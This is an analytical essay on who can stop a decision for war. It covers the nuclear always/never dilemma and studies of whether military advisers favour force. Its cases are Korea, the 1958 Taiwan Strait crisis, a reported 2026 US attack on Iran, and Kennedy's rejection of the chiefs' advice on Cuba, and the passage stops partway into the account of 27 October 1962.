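# Checks on escalation in military crises: who can stop a decision for war

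## How a decision for war is made and where it can be stopped

A decision to go to war usually involves many people. Intelligence officers report a threat, ministers and generals recommend a response, and a president or prime minister decides. Officers then turn the decision into orders for ships, aircraft or missiles and pass them down the chain of command, which runs from the leader to those who carry out the orders. Legislatures and allied governments are outside this chain but may also have a say. Any of these people might prevent an escalation, a step that makes a conflict wider or more violent, such as a first strike, an invasion or a first use of nuclear weapons (using them before an opponent has). It is harder to establish how many of them really could, because constitutions, treaties and military rules give them very different powers, and they do not always use the powers they have.

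### Advice, consultation and consent

Suppose the prime minister of a fictional country is considering bombing a missile site across the border. The head of the air force urges a strike before dawn. This is advice, which the prime minister may ignore. A treaty also requires the prime minister to telephone an allied government first. This is consultation, a duty to ask, and the strike can still go ahead if the ally objects. Consent is a power to refuse. If the constitution requires a vote of parliament and parliament votes no, the strike is unlawful.

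A veto point is a person or body whose agreement is legally or physically necessary for an action to go ahead. Parliament is one in this example. The ally might be another, regardless of what the treaty says, if the bombers must refuel at its base to reach the target. A parliament can also have a legal veto but little practical power to refuse, for example if it has to vote within the hour on secret intelligence it cannot check.

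The last barrier is a person who stops an escalation that every earlier check has allowed and no later check would have stopped. For example, a prime minister who refuses to sign the order is the last barrier if parliament has voted yes, the ally has opened its base, and the crews would have flown as soon as the order came. In real events, it is hard to prove that no later check would have worked, because nobody can observe what the crews would have done with an order that never came. Any claim that one person alone prevented a war therefore includes a guess about what people later in the chain would have done.

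### From warning to execution

Reporters and officials have described the American attack on Iran of 28 February 2026 closely enough to trace it from start to finish.

Intelligence agencies can warn leaders about the risks of an attack, but they cannot forbid it. According to Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission*, the American agencies assessed Iran's capabilities and warned of the regional risks, and the war still went ahead. Intelligence officers do influence which alarms reach leaders, and this can matter a great deal with nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* explains that American warning teams assign a level of confidence to any sign of incoming missiles, and that the president would probably hear of it only if that confidence were high enough. A team that judges a signal false may therefore stop an escalation before any leader knows of it, but it cannot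 stop a leader who wants to attack anyway.

The next stage is the recommendation, where participants can advise but have no power to refuse. Under the U.S. Code section *Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2024), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the committee of the country's most senior officers, is the president's principal military adviser. If another member submits a dissenting opinion, the chairman must present it at the same time as his own.

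President Trump had already turned down one attack on Iran in January. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he received presentations on his options and decided the consequences were too great. His envoy Steve Witkoff and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had urged caution, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to give sanctions time to work. Witkoff had heard Arab allies' worries directly, so their objections reached the president as further advice.

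Another ally, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, argued for a joint operation at a White House meeting on 11 February. When others in the room raised the risks, he acknowledged them and turned to the risks of inaction. According to The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), Trump's advisers left with the impression that the president had almost made up his mind.

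Ynet's *How Trump decided to strike Iran* describes the final meeting, on 26 February, at which Trump asked each participant for a view. Vice-President JD Vance repeated his opposition but said he would support the president if he went ahead. Others deferred to Trump without fully endorsing the attack. Secretary of State Marco Rubio thought the operation could degrade Iran's missile forces but should not go ahead if the aim was regime change. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, laid out the risks. Participants expressed plenty of doubt, but Trump did not need the consent of anyone in the room.

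The order followed the next afternoon. The U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* gives the president's message as Caine later relayed it: "Operation Epic Fury approved. No aborts. Good luck." Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Trump issued the order and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth conveyed it to Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East.

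Under the U.S. Code's *Combatant commands* provisions, the chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense to the commander of the forces concerned. A secretary could refuse to pass an order on, but the rule begins "Unless otherwise directed by the President", which appears to let the president bypass a reluctant secretary, so the secretary can delay an attack more easily than veto it. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is the country's top officer and commands none of these forces, but issues the execute order, the document that starts an operation. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Military Given Secret “Execute Order” on Cyber Operations* (2014) reproduces the Pentagon's definition, which says the chairman issues the order at the direction of the secretary "to implement a decision by the President to initiate military operations".

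At the last step, execution, officers must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, but a lawful order can still be a terrible idea. Even where the law is in doubt, the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for Congress, expects questions about the legality of a nuclear order to lead to consultations and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Some of the people in the chain of command for the strikes had also advised Trump beforehand. The Jerusalem Post lists Hegseth among the officials who briefed him, and places Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command with him in the Situation Room on the Thursday, a day before the order. An adviser whose doubts did not persuade the president seems unlikely to refuse his order a day later.

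The leader can also reverse the decision while the forces can still turn back. Nobody can recall land-based or submarine-based ballistic missiles after launch.

### Unauthorised attacks and unwise ones

This sequence can go wrong in two ways. Someone may attack without authority, such as a rogue commander, a thief, or a crew acting on a forged message, or the person entitled to give the order may give a bad one. In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, Dumbacher uses this distinction to sort American nuclear reforms. Past reforms were meant to prevent unauthorised launches and accidents, while the current debate is mostly about an unwise first strike.

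Locks, codes and authentication procedures help prevent a nuclear launch without a presidential order, but they do almost nothing to stop an unwise order from the president, because they check only whether an order is genuine. Knight-Boyle rates the chance of an unauthorized launch as extremely low thanks to these devices, but says that preventing an illegal, mistaken or needless launch depends on people and their willingness to stand firm.

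A safeguard against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons can make it harder to stop an authorised decision to use them. Under sole authority, one person may order their use without anyone else's agreement. In the United States that person is the president, and Dumbacher notes that Harry Truman introduced the practice to limit what his generals could do. It guarded against unauthorised use by taking the decision away from everyone else.

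A leader who gives an unwise order has either been misled, for instance by a false warning of attack, or understands the situation well enough and wants to attack anyway. More time and better information should help a misled leader but would do little to restrain one who is determined to attack. That leader can be stopped only if somebody else has the power to refuse.

### The always/never dilemma

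Adding such a power is hardest with nuclear weapons, because they must always be ready to fire on a valid order but must never go off by accident or without a valid order. Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, testimony to a US Senate committee, calls this the always/never dilemma.

The case for "always" rests on deterrence. An enemy that believes a first strike could leave an arsenal unusable has a strong reason to strike first, and early in a crisis. Forces that might not respond to a valid order could therefore bring on the war they exist to prevent. So governments pay for communications meant to survive an attack and train every level of command to act under the worst conditions. The case for "never" is that a single detonation might set off a spiral of retaliation. For this reason, weapons have sensors that keep the warhead inert until it has gone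 through the spin and altitude changes of a real flight. They also have permissive action links, which are coded locks that make a weapon useless to anyone without the code.

Each set of measures weakens the other. Predelegation, which gives commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances, helps with "always" because killing the president would no longer prevent a launch. Feaver and Geers explain the risk in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*. The permission is for a moment when all contact with political leaders has been lost, so the commander must already hold everything a legitimate launch order needs. That commander could also make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone below.

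Tighter control makes it harder to fire a weapon when ordered. A shared-key rule requires two or more people to act together before a weapon can fire, and each extra person is another who may be dead, out of reach or unwilling when the order comes. In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) argues more generally that strong oversight lengthens the time a state needs to respond, which exposes its weapons and leaders to an enemy's first strike. Very strict rules may also fail to secure control. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which subordinates who find the rules unworkable invent workarounds that their superiors do not fully understand.

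States settle this trade-off differently, and Arceneaux classifies them by when they give military commanders the ability to fire nuclear weapons: in peacetime, early in a crisis, or late in one. Late delegation is the least likely to turn a crisis into a nuclear war by accident or misjudgement, but it carries a greater risk that a surprise attack will leave the state unable to reply.

In this dilemma, "never" means never without a valid order. A reckless but valid order falls under "always", and the system is designed to carry it out quickly. A check on the leader would therefore reduce readiness, by an amount that depends on the scenario. The Congressional Research Service reports broad agreement that a president under nuclear attack would have no time to seek approval from Congress or other officials. Some members of Congress and outside analysts argue that a president considering using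 nuclear weapons first, in less extreme circumstances, would have time.

### The argument and its premises

All this raises the possibility that, for all the people involved, a war sometimes depends on one of them. The argument runs as follows.

1. Military advisers tend to recommend force in a crisis.
2. Their advice binds nobody, so only the leader can turn it down.
3. Those who carry out orders rarely stop them.
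4. Governments inform or consult legislatures and allies, and seldom ask for their consent.
5. The remaining checks tend to fail together.

Therefore one person's judgement can be the only barrier between a recommendation to attack and a war.

The conclusion is about what can happen, so one sound case would establish it. The best-known candidate is October 1962, when President Kennedy rejected a recommendation to attack Cuba. The premises matter more for estimating how often to expect such cases.

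Premise 1 bears directly on that frequency and describes at most a tendency. In the Iran decisions of 2026, several civilian advisers urged caution or opposed the attack, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs set out its risks. Premise 2 has firm support in American law but may not hold everywhere. According to Arceneaux, Russia's procedure for authorising nuclear use requires the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to act jointly. Premise 3 does not rule out officers changing an order without refusing it, and a smaller attack or a week's delay might keep a crisis from becoming a war.

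Premise 5 matters most. If four checks each miss a bad decision three times in ten and fail independently, all four will miss the same decision less than once in a hundred times, and it should be very rare for only one last check to stand in the way. If a single fault defeats all four at once, the figure could be close to three in ten. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a false warning that everybody believes would be an example. Whether several weak checks add up to a strong one therefore depends almost entirely on how independently they fail.

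The premises do not require the leader to be wise, or even reluctant to go to war. CSIS's *A Sobering Duty*, a study of American presidents' experience with nuclear command, found that the war plans generally horrified them and that they sought to avoid nuclear use. But this pattern comes from a small number of people, and no rule requires the next president to follow it.

If the leader is the one who wants to attack, premise 1 no longer applies and the others work against restraint. Advisers may all object, but their advice isn't binding. Officers rarely stop an order, and legislatures and allies mostly hear about it or give an opinion. The leader's wish can even act as the common fault, since the leader often chooses the advisers and commands the officers. Dumbacher calls the president "the final check" on the military and the intelligence agencies, and under these premises there is no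 further check after the president. Slovic and McDermott (2026) wrote *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* during the Iran war with this danger in mind. They look to legislators and senior military and civilian officials for restraint, but if premises 2 to 4 are right, these people can seldom do more than object.

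## Whether military advisers press for war more than civilians do

Premise 1 is that military advisers tend to recommend force in a crisis. Most research addresses a slightly different question, which is whether officers recommend force more often than civilians do. Even if officers and civilians recommended it equally often, the leader might still have to reject many proposals to attack.

### Why officers might favour force or fear it

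Alexis de Tocqueville argued in 1835 that officers want war because armies grow in wartime, which creates the promotions they want. Van Evera's *Militarism* (2001) rejects this. He finds no evidence that armed forces gain from war as organisations, or think they do, and quotes a Tsarist officer's complaint that war "spoils the armies". On his account, they want money, prestige and freedom from civilian interference, and they get these by persuading civilians that force is necessary and works. "Militaries seek to persuade civilians to buy force, not to use it," he writes. But their arguments exaggerate the hostility of other states, the ease of conquest and the advantage of striking first, and ministers who have heard them for years may act on them in a crisis. Officers may also come to believe these arguments themselves, which Van Evera calls blowback.

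Some habits of military planning also encourage officers to press for war. Offensive doctrines are attractive because an attacker can choose the time and place of battle and carry out a rehearsed plan. Planners have to prepare for the worst an enemy could do, and they can easily come to expect it. A plan also becomes less effective while the government deliberates, because the enemy can use the time to disperse its aircraft or hide its missiles. An officer who fears losing the initiative will therefore want an immediate decision, even if he would prefer no war.

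Officers also have good reasons to be cautious, because they know how often operations go wrong and most of those who die are under their command. Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs from 1989 to 1993, called himself a "reluctant warrior". According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Reluctant Warriors*, he and other officers of his generation dreaded another Vietnam. Powell wanted the United States to fight only as a last resort, for vital interests and clear objectives, with public support and overwhelming force. Those conditions would rule out many small interventions but make the remaining wars bigger.

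### What the studies found

The most direct test of the premise is to examine what officers advised. Betts's *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises*, first published in 1977, does this for 20 American decisions about whether to intervene and ten about whether to escalate, including Korea, Berlin, Cuba and Vietnam. Van Evera relies on the book for his judgement that American officers were no more hawkish than civilians between 1945 and 1972. He adds that their advice has, if anything, grown more dovish relative to civilian thinking since then.

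In *Military Influence And the Post-Vietnam Use of Force*, Petraeus (1989) examined the cases from 1973 onwards and found that the military's voice was "neither the most bellicose nor the most commanding". Petraeus was a serving army officer with some stake in his profession's reputation, but his result agrees with Betts's.

Thirty decisions by one country are a small sample, and a researcher has to judge whose advice was more aggressive in each case. Still, the evidence counts against the idea that an adviser's job determines his opinion. In 1969 Secretary of State William Rogers opposed bombing Cambodia, while Defense Secretary Melvin Laird approved of it. Three years later Rogers consented to sending B-52 bombers against industrial sites around Hanoi and Haiphong, which Laird opposed.

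Outside the United States the record is more mixed. In what he calls a back-of-the-envelope count, Van Evera finds that officers pressed civilians for war in Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia before 1914, in Japan before 1941, and in Israel, Egypt and Jordan before the 1967 war. His counterexamples are Marshal Mannerheim, who tried to pull Finland's civilian leaders back from war in 1939; the Italian chief of staff who advised Mussolini against war in 1940; Hitler's generals in the 1930s; and the Soviet commanders who opposed invading Afghanistan.

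Van Evera finds officers somewhat more hawkish than civilians overall, but the difference disappears when he excludes countries where the military had probably come to believe its own propaganda, including imperial Germany and Japan. Excluding them is reasonable for testing whether officers have an innate taste for war, but less so for testing premise 1, because a leader whose generals are urging an attack faces the same decision whatever the source of their enthusiasm.

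*Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser 2004) statistically compares states under military government with states under civilian control, and finds the military governments significantly more prone to start militarised conflicts. One explanation Sechser considers is that officers have incentives to use force, but civilian leaders who can punish them for a failed operation keep those incentives in check. He therefore measures the strength of civilian control, and finds that states with strong control start fewer military actions on average.

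Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, divided dictatorships by who, if anyone, can hold the leader to account. In a junta, the leader answers to other officers, and Weeks expects officers to be more willing to use force than civilian insiders. In a personalist regime, no effective group can restrain or remove the leader, and the people who come to lead such regimes tend to be unusually willing to fight. Weeks found that civilian dictatorships with a party elite powerful enough to punish a reckless leader were no more belligerent overall than democracies.

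These results conflict with the American evidence less than they first appear to. Betts and Petraeus studied officers who advised an elected president and could lose their jobs, while Sechser's military rulers had no civilian above them. Officers might be cautious as advisers and aggressive as rulers. Another possible explanation is that officers may be more likely to seize power in countries with dangerous neighbours, and such countries would get into more conflicts under any government. In any case, a ruling general makes the decision himself, so his record is only indirect evidence of what generals recommend when someone else decides.

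### Whether to fight and how hard

Military advisers may be more reluctant than civilians to start a war but favour using more force once it has begun. Gelpi and Feaver (2002), in *Speak softly and carry a big stick?*, found this pattern in American history from 1816 to 1992. They compared the country's record in militarised disputes with the share of military veterans in the executive branch and the legislature, reasoning that veterans' opinions about force are closer to those of serving officers than to those of other civilians. When the share of veterans was higher, the United States was less likely to start a dispute but used more force once a dispute had begun.

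The second finding is harder to interpret than the first. If a government full of veterans avoids minor quarrels, the disputes it does start will be more serious, which might need more force whoever was in charge. But other evidence supports the finding. Betts found that officers were more willing than civilians to escalate once American forces were committed, though no more eager to commit them. Petraeus found that senior officers had considerable influence in discussions of how to use force.

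Vietnam is the usual example. Time's *The Military* records the forces' consistent complaint that limits on the number and use of American troops gave the other side a decisive advantage. Some local commanders shelled fields at random to harass the enemy. They refused to stop until a fellow officer, General Andrew Goodpaster, persuaded them on military grounds, arguing for precise targeting and economy with ammunition.

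Premise 1 therefore looks much stronger for escalation within a war than for the decision to start one. If a president overrules cautious generals and starts a war, the same generals may want to widen it some months later.

### Korea, 1950–51

When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson led the argument for a military response, while General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had doubts about sending ground troops. Later that year, after China entered the war and drove the United Nations forces south, their commander, General Douglas MacArthur, pressed for a wider war. He proposed to blockade the Chinese coast, bomb Chinese industry and bring in troops from Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan. President Truman wanted to keep the fighting inside Korea. MacArthur continued to argue his case in public, and Truman dismissed him in April 1951.

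World Politics Review's *When Generals Shape National Policy* treats MacArthur's campaign as a rare breach of the custom that officers advise in private and then carry out the president's decision. He did not speak for the American military as a whole. The Joint Chiefs had considered some of the same measures in January, when they feared that China might push the army out of Korea altogether, but they dropped them once the front held. They supported his dismissal on military grounds, and Bradley told senators that extending the war to China would mean "the wrong war, at the wrong place, at the wrong time". MacArthur was responsible for one theatre, where his army had just suffered a terrible defeat, while the chiefs also had to think about defending Europe with the same limited forces.

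The chiefs were also willing to widen the war in some circumstances. That same April they drafted an order permitting air attacks on bases in China if Chinese aircraft launched a major attack from there. They kept it from MacArthur because they feared he would use it too readily.

As the Korean War continued, General Mark Clark, a later commander there, drew up plans for an all-out assault, which Dwight Eisenhower dismissed as "madness", according to The Nation's *Why Armed Conflicts Almost Never Achieve Their Stated Goals*. In 1954, however, Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff and MacArthur's successor in Korea, opposed American intervention in Indochina.

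### The Taiwan Strait, 1958

The 1958 crisis is better evidence for premise 1, because the recommendation came from the top of the military. On 23 August Chinese artillery began a heavy bombardment of Quemoy, a small island held by Chiang's forces just off the mainland. American plans for defending it assumed the early use of nuclear weapons. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the United States would first use small nuclear bombs on nearby airfields. If China kept up its attack, he said, there would be no alternative to nuclear strikes deep inside the country, as far north as Shanghai. Twining expected this to bring nuclear retaliation against Taiwan and possibly against the American bases on Okinawa. He argued that if national policy was to defend the islands, the country had to accept the consequences. Much of this comes from Morton Halperin's 1966 history for the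 RAND Corporation. Parts of it were still officially secret when Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, made them public.

Eisenhower told the military to plan on using conventional weapons first and kept the nuclear decision for himself. American warships escorted supply convoys most of the way to Quemoy. The island held out, and in October China suspended the bombardment.

President Eisenhower declined the first step of a plan that his most senior military adviser had presented and expected to end in nuclear retaliation. It is less clear that Eisenhower was the last check on escalation, because he never had to decide what to do if the convoys failed, and he did not rule out using nuclear weapons in that case.

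The chiefs of 1958 were also recommending what civilian policy had equipped them to do. Eisenhower's "New Look" defence policy relied on nuclear weapons as a cheaper substitute for large conventional forces, and Van Evera notes that American military leaders had strongly resisted it. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was also willing to consider using nuclear weapons. Officers who are not unusually eager for war can therefore still recommend an alarming plan, because earlier decisions left them with few others.

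### Iran, 2026

In February 2026, before that month's attack on Iran, General Caine told the president and his senior aides at a White House meeting that a major operation would be risky, according to The Washington Post's *Trump's top general foresees acute risks in an attack on Iran*. He said that the defence of Israel and support for Ukraine had run down American munitions, and that allies were unwilling to help. In separate meetings at the Pentagon, he raised the scale and complexity of a campaign and the danger of American casualties. The article relied on anonymous sources for its accounts of these private conversations.

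Axios' *Trump's top general warns of Iran strike risks* cited two sources for Caine's warning that the United States could become entangled in a prolonged conflict. Its sources disagreed about his attitude. One called him a "reluctant warrior" on Iran, though he had fully supported the January raid that captured the Venezuelan president. Another, with direct knowledge of his thinking, said he was "clear-eyed and realistic" and not sceptical of a campaign. A senior official also denied that he had expressed scepticism. On either account, he treated two operations a few weeks apart quite differently, which suggests that he was judging each operation and had no fixed attitude to force.

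President Trump called it "100 percent incorrect" that Caine was "against us going to war with Iran", and wrote that in Caine's opinion a war would be "something easily won" (Kemp and Dunlop, 2026, *Trump denies top US officer warned of Iran strike risks*). The first statement denies something the news stories had not claimed. Boot's *Trump Should Take the U.S. Military's Warning on Iran Seriously* points out that they described Caine as neither supporting nor opposing the strikes and only raising concerns about how a campaign would unfold. The second statement contradicts the reporting, and the Post's sources flatly disagreed with it. Caine could have settled the matter, but his office would say only that he presents options and their risks to civilian leaders, and does so "confidentially". The public therefore heard the general's opinion from the president, who could describe it as he liked.

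Caine was also the only military leader to brief Trump on Iran in the weeks before these reports. Axios reported that Admiral Cooper, who would command the operation, had not spoken to the president since the crisis began in early January, and a senior official confirmed it. Cooper's predecessor had briefed both Trump and Joe Biden on Iran. Trump may have heard less military disagreement because he spoke to so few officers.

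The strongest calls for an attack came from civilians. Senator Lindsey Graham told Axios that he wanted Trump to ignore the advisers counselling against bombing, and Prime Minister Netanyahu was also pressing for strikes. Defense Secretary Hegseth's role is disputed. The Washington Post's *Trump, Hegseth clashed at Camp David over Iran missile depletion concerns*, published in August, cited multiple unnamed officials who said that he had been one of the biggest early advocates and had convinced Trump that the win would be quick and relatively easy. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the claims about Hegseth's position fictional.

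Several of the reported warnings proved correct. In the first month, American forces fired more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles and over 1,000 Patriot and THAAD air-defence interceptors. More than five months after the first strikes, 18 American service members had died and the two countries were at a stalemate. Trump announced he had ordered and then called off "the biggest attack since World War II", pending talks. One of the Post's anonymous sources said shortages of missiles and interceptors were part of the reason he had held back from further massive strikes, though Trump insisted the country had "massive amounts" of munitions. If the source was right, the shortages helped restrain Trump in August, although a warning about them had not stopped him in February.

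By then other officers were objecting as well. The Jerusalem Post's *US military chiefs warn Hegseth that Iran war is weakening forces* cites a Washington Post report on how commanders responded to a classified document of 14 August that kept some troops in the Middle East until 2027. The navy's top admiral and the commanders for Europe, the Pacific and Latin America answered "non-concur", meaning they disagreed with the order but would carry it out. The army and air force noted significant risks. The account again relies on unnamed sources, and Parnell declined to discuss any non-concurrences.

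These officers objected to the length of deployments, not the war itself, although one source said that military leaders thought it had been "too much for too long". Their reasons were partly institutional. A commander in the Pacific wants ships in the Pacific, just as the chiefs of 1951 did not want to commit resources to Asia that they might need in Europe. Van Evera shows how an armed service's interests can lead it to exaggerate the usefulness of force, but in this case similar interests gave officers a reason to oppose prolonging a war.

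### How far the premise holds

For the United States since 1945, the evidence goes against the claim that officers press for war more than civilians do. The claim is better supported for decisions about how much force to use once a war has begun, and for countries where officers govern or the leader answers to them. The most senior US officers have clearly favoured dangerous attacks at times, including in Twining's plans in 1958 and the Joint Chiefs' advice on Cuba in 1962. But premise 1 as it stands treats something that has happened repeatedly as a disposition of the military profession.

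The wider argument requires only that influential advisers sometimes recommend an attack, whether they are generals, ministers, senators or allied leaders. This premise is easier to defend than the claim that military advisers press for war more than civilians do, but it is less informative. When the generals are the cautious ones, a leader who rejects an attack has respected advisers on his side, so he is less alone than the argument suggests, at least until the moment of decision.

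Military caution is still a weak check, because premise 2 applies to warnings as well as recommendations. The Washington Post reported that Caine would support whatever the president decided and did not want to be seen as taking any option off the table.

Requiring the chiefs' consent, rather than just their advice, would give such warnings legal force, but it might also change the advice. If Sechser is right, the caution of American officers may depend on civilian control, which a veto would weaken. Officers who believe in overwhelming force could also use a veto to block a limited strike until the president agreed to a larger one.

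## How Kennedy turned down the recommendation to attack Cuba

Between 16 and 28 October 1962, the Joint Chiefs of Staff repeatedly urged President John F. Kennedy to bomb Cuba, where the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles, but he never gave the order. This is the strongest case for premise 2, which holds that military advice is not binding and that only the leader can reject it. It is also unusually well documented, because Kennedy recorded many of the meetings without telling most of the participants.

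### The tapes and the memoir

For years the best-known account of the crisis was *Thirteen Days*, a memoir by Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, published in 1969 after his death. Historians grew more suspicious of it once they could compare it with the recordings. Sheldon Stern, who has written three books on the tapes, argues in History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)* that the tapes show the memoir is not a reliable record of the meetings.

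Welch and Blight (1987), in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, note that Robert Kennedy claimed in his memoir to have suggested the reply to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that helped to end the crisis, but that on the tape other advisers raise the idea before he does. The memoir also obscured a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Theodore Sorensen, the president's counsel and speechwriter, edited the book and admitted in 1989 that he had cut the passages describing an explicit deal.

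The record of the chiefs' own meetings is poorer. Naftali and Zelikow write in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* that the original transcripts apparently no longer exist, so historians rely on handwritten notes from 1976 and a typed copy from 1993. The copy probably contains at least one error, since it lists "Trade Cuba?" among the chiefs' recommendations, where "Invade Cuba?" would make much more sense. The notes are still the best evidence of what the chiefs told each other when Kennedy was not there.

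### 16 October: an air strike as the first choice

Kennedy learned of the missiles on the morning of 16 October, from photographs that a U-2 spy plane had taken two days earlier. He called together a group of advisers who became known as ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. At their first meeting, which was taped, he said that they were certainly going to take out the missiles. After lunch he told Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, that the alternatives were "to go in by air and wipe them out" or to find another way to make them unusable. Stevenson asked him to explore a peaceful solution first. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, thought, like Kennedy, that the United States would have to destroy the missiles it had found.

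The chiefs wanted a bigger attack. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16* record that General Earle Wheeler of the army and Admiral George Anderson of the navy wanted air strikes followed by an invasion. General David Shoup of the Marine Corps preferred to give the Soviets an ultimatum first. The chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, doubted the need for an invasion, which he thought would help Khrushchev by tying up 250,000 troops ashore. But they all agreed that if Kennedy decided to bomb only the missiles, they would advise him to do nothing instead. Taylor told him that evening that such a strike would invite reprisals from the forces it left untouched.

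McNamara said at the same meeting that the air force alone could fly more than 700 sorties (single-aircraft flights) a day, though attacking only the missile sites would take far fewer. Taylor thought the full air attack might take five days, which would give Kennedy time to decide whether to invade.

On the first day, Kennedy was not holding anyone back, and practical delays did more to prevent an attack. The earliest date for a strike was Saturday 20 October, and Taylor wanted two or three more days of photography before anyone settled on targets, saying there was "no hurry in our book". At the evening meeting, McNamara outlined a course between diplomacy and bombing, in which the navy would stop further offensive weapons from reaching Cuba while American aircraft openly watched the island. Within hours, an adviser had thus raised the blockade that Kennedy eventually chose.

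### 19 October: the chiefs and Berlin

By the night of 18 October Kennedy and many of his advisers were leaning towards a blockade, and Taylor told the chiefs so the next morning. According to the State Department's notes for 19 October, General Curtis LeMay of the air force said that a blockade of offensive weapons only would be "sure disaster". The chiefs agreed to recommend a surprise attack on a broad set of military targets, combined with surveillance and a complete blockade. Wheeler, LeMay and Anderson also wanted an invasion, but Taylor would agree only to prepare for one. The chiefs then drove to the White House to see the president.

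*The Presidential Recordings John F. Kennedy The Great Crises, Volume Two* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) contains the transcript of what followed. Kennedy began with Berlin. The United States and its allies held the western half of the city, deep inside communist East Germany, but could not hope to defend it with conventional forces. If the United States attacked Cuba, Kennedy said, the Soviets would have a clear excuse to take West Berlin. The European allies, who cared about Berlin and not about Cuba, would say the Americans had lost the city because they lacked the nerve to put up with the missiles. He would then have only one way to respond, "which is to fire nuclear weapons—which is a hell of an alternative". He did not think he could accept the missiles either, and he worried that the Soviets might answer a blockade of Cuba with a blockade of Berlin.

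LeMay argued that the Soviets would not retaliate for an attack on Cuba if Kennedy made clear that he would fight for Berlin, and that they would press harder on the city if the United States did nothing. He said a blockade would give them time to hide the missiles and would end in war anyway, on worse terms. "This is almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich," he told the president, whose father had supported appeasement as ambassador in London. Kennedy was not persuaded that the Soviets could let the United States destroy their missiles, "kill a lot of Russians and not do anything".

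The chiefs' case had some merit. Khrushchev was already pressing the West over Berlin, and if the government had tolerated the missiles after publicly warning against them, its other threats might have been harder to believe. But the chiefs' military argument was weaker than it sounded. LeMay said that the mobile missiles would "disappear into the woods" once the Soviets knew the Americans had found them, but Naftali and Zelikow note that they were far too large to move into dense woodland with all their equipment. Shoup, one of the chiefs, undermined part of their case. He could not see how to explain attacking these missiles when the Soviet Union had been aiming much greater firepower at the United States for months, though he still concluded that removing them would need a large force. Kennedy seemed to find Shoup's doubt more convincing than his conclusion, and said that the missiles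 added to the danger but did not create it.

Kennedy had probably not fully made up his mind when he met the chiefs, although Stern argues in History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 4)* that he was there to reveal a decision and not to consult them. Kennedy asked when the air force could strike (Sunday at the earliest, though the chiefs preferred Tuesday) and how effective bombing would be. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had switched overnight to supporting an air strike. According to Bundy's private notes, Kennedy asked him just after the meeting to keep that option open. Naftali and Zelikow think Kennedy left Washington that morning less sure of the blockade than he had been.

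Kennedy did not win over the chiefs. The tape kept running after he left and recorded Shoup congratulating LeMay for having "pulled the rug right out from under him". Shoup was most afraid that Kennedy would attack piecemeal, hitting a few missiles and then something else.

### Who backed the blockade

ExComm brought Kennedy the two options the next afternoon. The JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962) show fairly clearly how his advisers were divided. McNamara, Stevenson and Secretary of State Dean Rusk supported a blockade. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, opposed starting with a surprise attack but was willing to consider one later. Bundy, Taylor and the chiefs supported the air strike. Robert Kennedy told the meeting that the Treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, and the director of the CIA, John McCone, also supported it with minor variations,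 but both men spoke for a blockade followed by an air strike within about 72 hours if the missiles stayed. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, also wanted a blockade first and a strike afterwards, with enough warning for Soviet personnel to leave. Robert Kennedy favoured a similar combination.

McNamara made the fullest case against the strike. He said the chiefs' plan involved 800 sorties and would kill several thousand Russians. At best it would destroy two-thirds of the missiles, and the rest might still be fired. It would probably lead to an invasion and a Soviet response that the United States could not control. Taylor answered that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles before the Soviets camouflaged them.

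The president chose the blockade, but he also ordered preparations for a strike within three days, limited to the missiles and their sites. The chiefs had said that such a limited attack would be worse than none. Taylor repeated their recommendation to also attack Soviet fighters and bombers, but he did not persuade the president.

Back at the Pentagon, Taylor told his colleagues that it had not been "one of our better days". He thought that Rusk, McNamara and Stevenson had cast the decisive votes, according to the State Department's notes for 20 October, although their votes could not bind the president. Kennedy had told Taylor that he knew the chiefs were unhappy and trusted them to support him, and Taylor had promised to do so. Wheeler said he had never thought he would see the day when he wanted to go to war.

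Kennedy turned down his military advisers' recommendation to attack Cuba. Only he had the power to refuse it, but his secretaries of state and defense agreed with him.

### 27 October: the second recommendation

Kennedy announced the blockade, which he called a quarantine, on 22 October. It stopped further deliveries, but work on the missile sites continued. On 26 October Khrushchev sent a long private letter suggesting that he might withdraw the weapons if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning Moscow radio broadcast a tougher offer, in which the United States would also have to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. That afternoon ExComm heard that a Soviet anti-aircraft missile had shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. (Soviet officers on the island had fired without permission from Moscow, but nobody in Washington knew that.)

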